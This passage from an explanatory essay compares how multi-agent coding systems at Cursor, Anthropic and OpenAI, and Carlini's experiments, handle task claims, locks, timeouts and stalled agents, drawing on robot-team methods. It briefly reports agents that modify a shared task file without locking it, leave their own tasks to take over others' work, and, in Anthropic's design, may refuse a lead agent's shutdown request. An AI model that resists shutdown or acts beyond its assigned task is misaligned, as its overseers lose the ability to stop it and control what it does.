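Carlini's rules do not include an expiry time for claims. If an agent crashes after creating its file, the file remains and the other agents keep avoiding the task. If 1% of 2,000 sessions crashed while holding a claim, 20 tasks would stay locked until an agent or person noticed and deleted the files.

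An agent could not safely delete a file just because it was old, since the holder might still be working. MURDOCH's contracts, which expire unless both sides renew them, would suit this system well. The software that runs the agents could renew a claim whenever the holder completed a step. It would also have to reject uploads from any agent whose claim had expired, so that a slow holder could not overwrite its successor's work.

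The agents could not have run such a timer themselves. Carlini found that Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so the surrounding software had to include a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

### A lock that stops the whole team

An abandoned lock does much more damage when it covers the whole task list than when it covers a single task. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, the code editor company, in which agents with equal status coordinated through one shared file. An agent had to lock the file, read what the others were doing, claim a task, update the file and unlock it. No other agent could claim a task until the file was unlocked.

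The agents held the lock on the file too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have, though Lin gives the figure as one to three in *Towards self-driving codebases*. More detailed instructions did not help. The agents also had a tool for waiting until another agent finished, but rarely used it.

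Lin then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its update failed if another agent had changed the file since it was read. An absent agent could no longer block the rest, but the agents now chose small, safe changes, and none of them took on the hard problems.

In the final design, planning agents divide the project into tasks, and each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, so agents don't compete for a shared file. The worker then sends the planner a report with its results, concerns and any departures from the plan. At its peak, this system made about 1,000 code changes an hour, and it ran for a week without human intervention.

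An earlier version waited for every worker before starting the next round, so the slowest one held up the team. In the final version, planners continue as reports arrive. Lin mostly dealt with slow workers by making fewer agents depend on them. This reduces waiting without anyone having to judge whether a worker is slow or stuck, but it does not help with a task that everything else depends on.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar mix of central control and agents claiming their own tasks. A lead agent creates tasks, which it can assign or leave for teammates to claim. A brief lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and a teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are completed.

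A teammate that finishes its work takes the next unassigned task. Under this rule, a stuck teammate keeps its task, and everything that depends on that task stays blocked until the lead or the user steps in. The feature is experimental, and Anthropic warns of known problems with task coordination and shutdown.

Two of the other rules affect who has authority over a task. A teammate can send its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves it immediately, without the lead's review. The teammate's actions must still pass the usual permission checks. A teammate may also refuse the lead's request to shut down and explain why. The refusal is binding only between agents, because the user can stop any teammate by pressing a key.

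### Restarting a stalled agent

Symphony, which OpenAI released in April 2026, assigns coding agents to tickets on a project's task board and takes tasks away from agents that stop responding. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*, it restarts agents that crash or stall, and engineers review the results.

Symphony checks the board at regular intervals. According to All Things How, it first looks for running agents that have produced no activity for longer than a set time. It then updates the status of their tickets and stops any agent whose ticket someone has closed. It hands out new work only after these steps, starting with the highest priority and then the oldest ticket, and skips any ticket that an agent has already claimed.

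When an agent exceeds the time limit, Symphony ends its process and tries again (gyliu513, 2026). This ensures that a silent agent isn't still working on the task when the next attempt starts. As in the Isis toolkit, a healthy agent may also be stopped. But each ticket has its own workspace, so the next attempt can presumably use any files the last one left.

A fixed limit can still fail repeatedly. If the limit is 5 minutes and a task requires a test that runs for 8 minutes without producing any activity, Symphony would stop every attempt at the same point. Doubling the limit after each failure would let the second attempt finish. The check also misses an agent that is busy but making no progress, as does the step counter in the Agent Status Protocol.

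Symphony handles a person's decision to end a task better than an ALLIANCE team with a stop button on each robot would have. When someone closes a ticket, the agent working on it stops, and no other agent picks it up.

### Agents that leave their own tasks

Coding agents sometimes took over others' problems because those problems were blocking them. At one stage, Lin required the whole program to be free of errors before any agent could save a change, so one small mistake stopped all of them. Worker agents left their own tasks to fix it, and many tried at once and undid each other's changes.

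Lin solved this by allowing a small number of errors at any time. An agent could then carry on with its own work and trust that another agent would soon fix an error. This removed the reason to take over and worked better than demanding perfection, but someone has to clean up the program before release.

Carlini's agents had a similar problem when they began to compile the Linux kernel. This was one huge task, so claiming tasks could not stop them from duplicating work. All 16 hit the same error, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini used an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files and gave each agent a different random selection to compile with the new compiler. The agents then hit different errors and could work in parallel again.

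### What these systems took from robotics

Several methods from robot teams have reappeared in these systems, often without the parts that dealt with slow teammates. The last column describes how each system should work, except in entries that mention a developer's experience, which describe observed behaviour.

| Method in robot teams | Counterpart among coding agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a claim (ALLIANCE) | Lock files and shared task lists | Lin saw agents hold, forget and ignore locks |
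| Timeout for a silent holder | Symphony's limit on inactivity | Documented design |
| Checking the holder's progress (MURDOCH) | Automated tests, and a "judge" agent at Cursor | Carlini found good tests essential; Lin later removed the judge |
| Contracts that expire unless renewed (MURDOCH) | None in the systems above | Not applicable |
| Giving up after too long (acquiescence) | None as a fixed rule | Lin reports that agents sometimes ran far too long |
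| Learning how long each teammate needs (L-ALLIANCE) | None in the systems above | Not applicable |
| Bidding for tasks | None; a planner assigns work or a free agent takes it | Not applicable |

A team of copies of the same model may lose little by not using bidding, because the copies have similar abilities and no distance to travel. Learned waiting times would be more useful, because coding tasks take anywhere from seconds to hours and a single limit suits few of them.

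Limits are also easier to test in software, because an agent whose task has been taken over can keep working on a separate copy of the code. An operator could let a random sample of supposedly stalled agents continue this way and count how many finish before their replacements.
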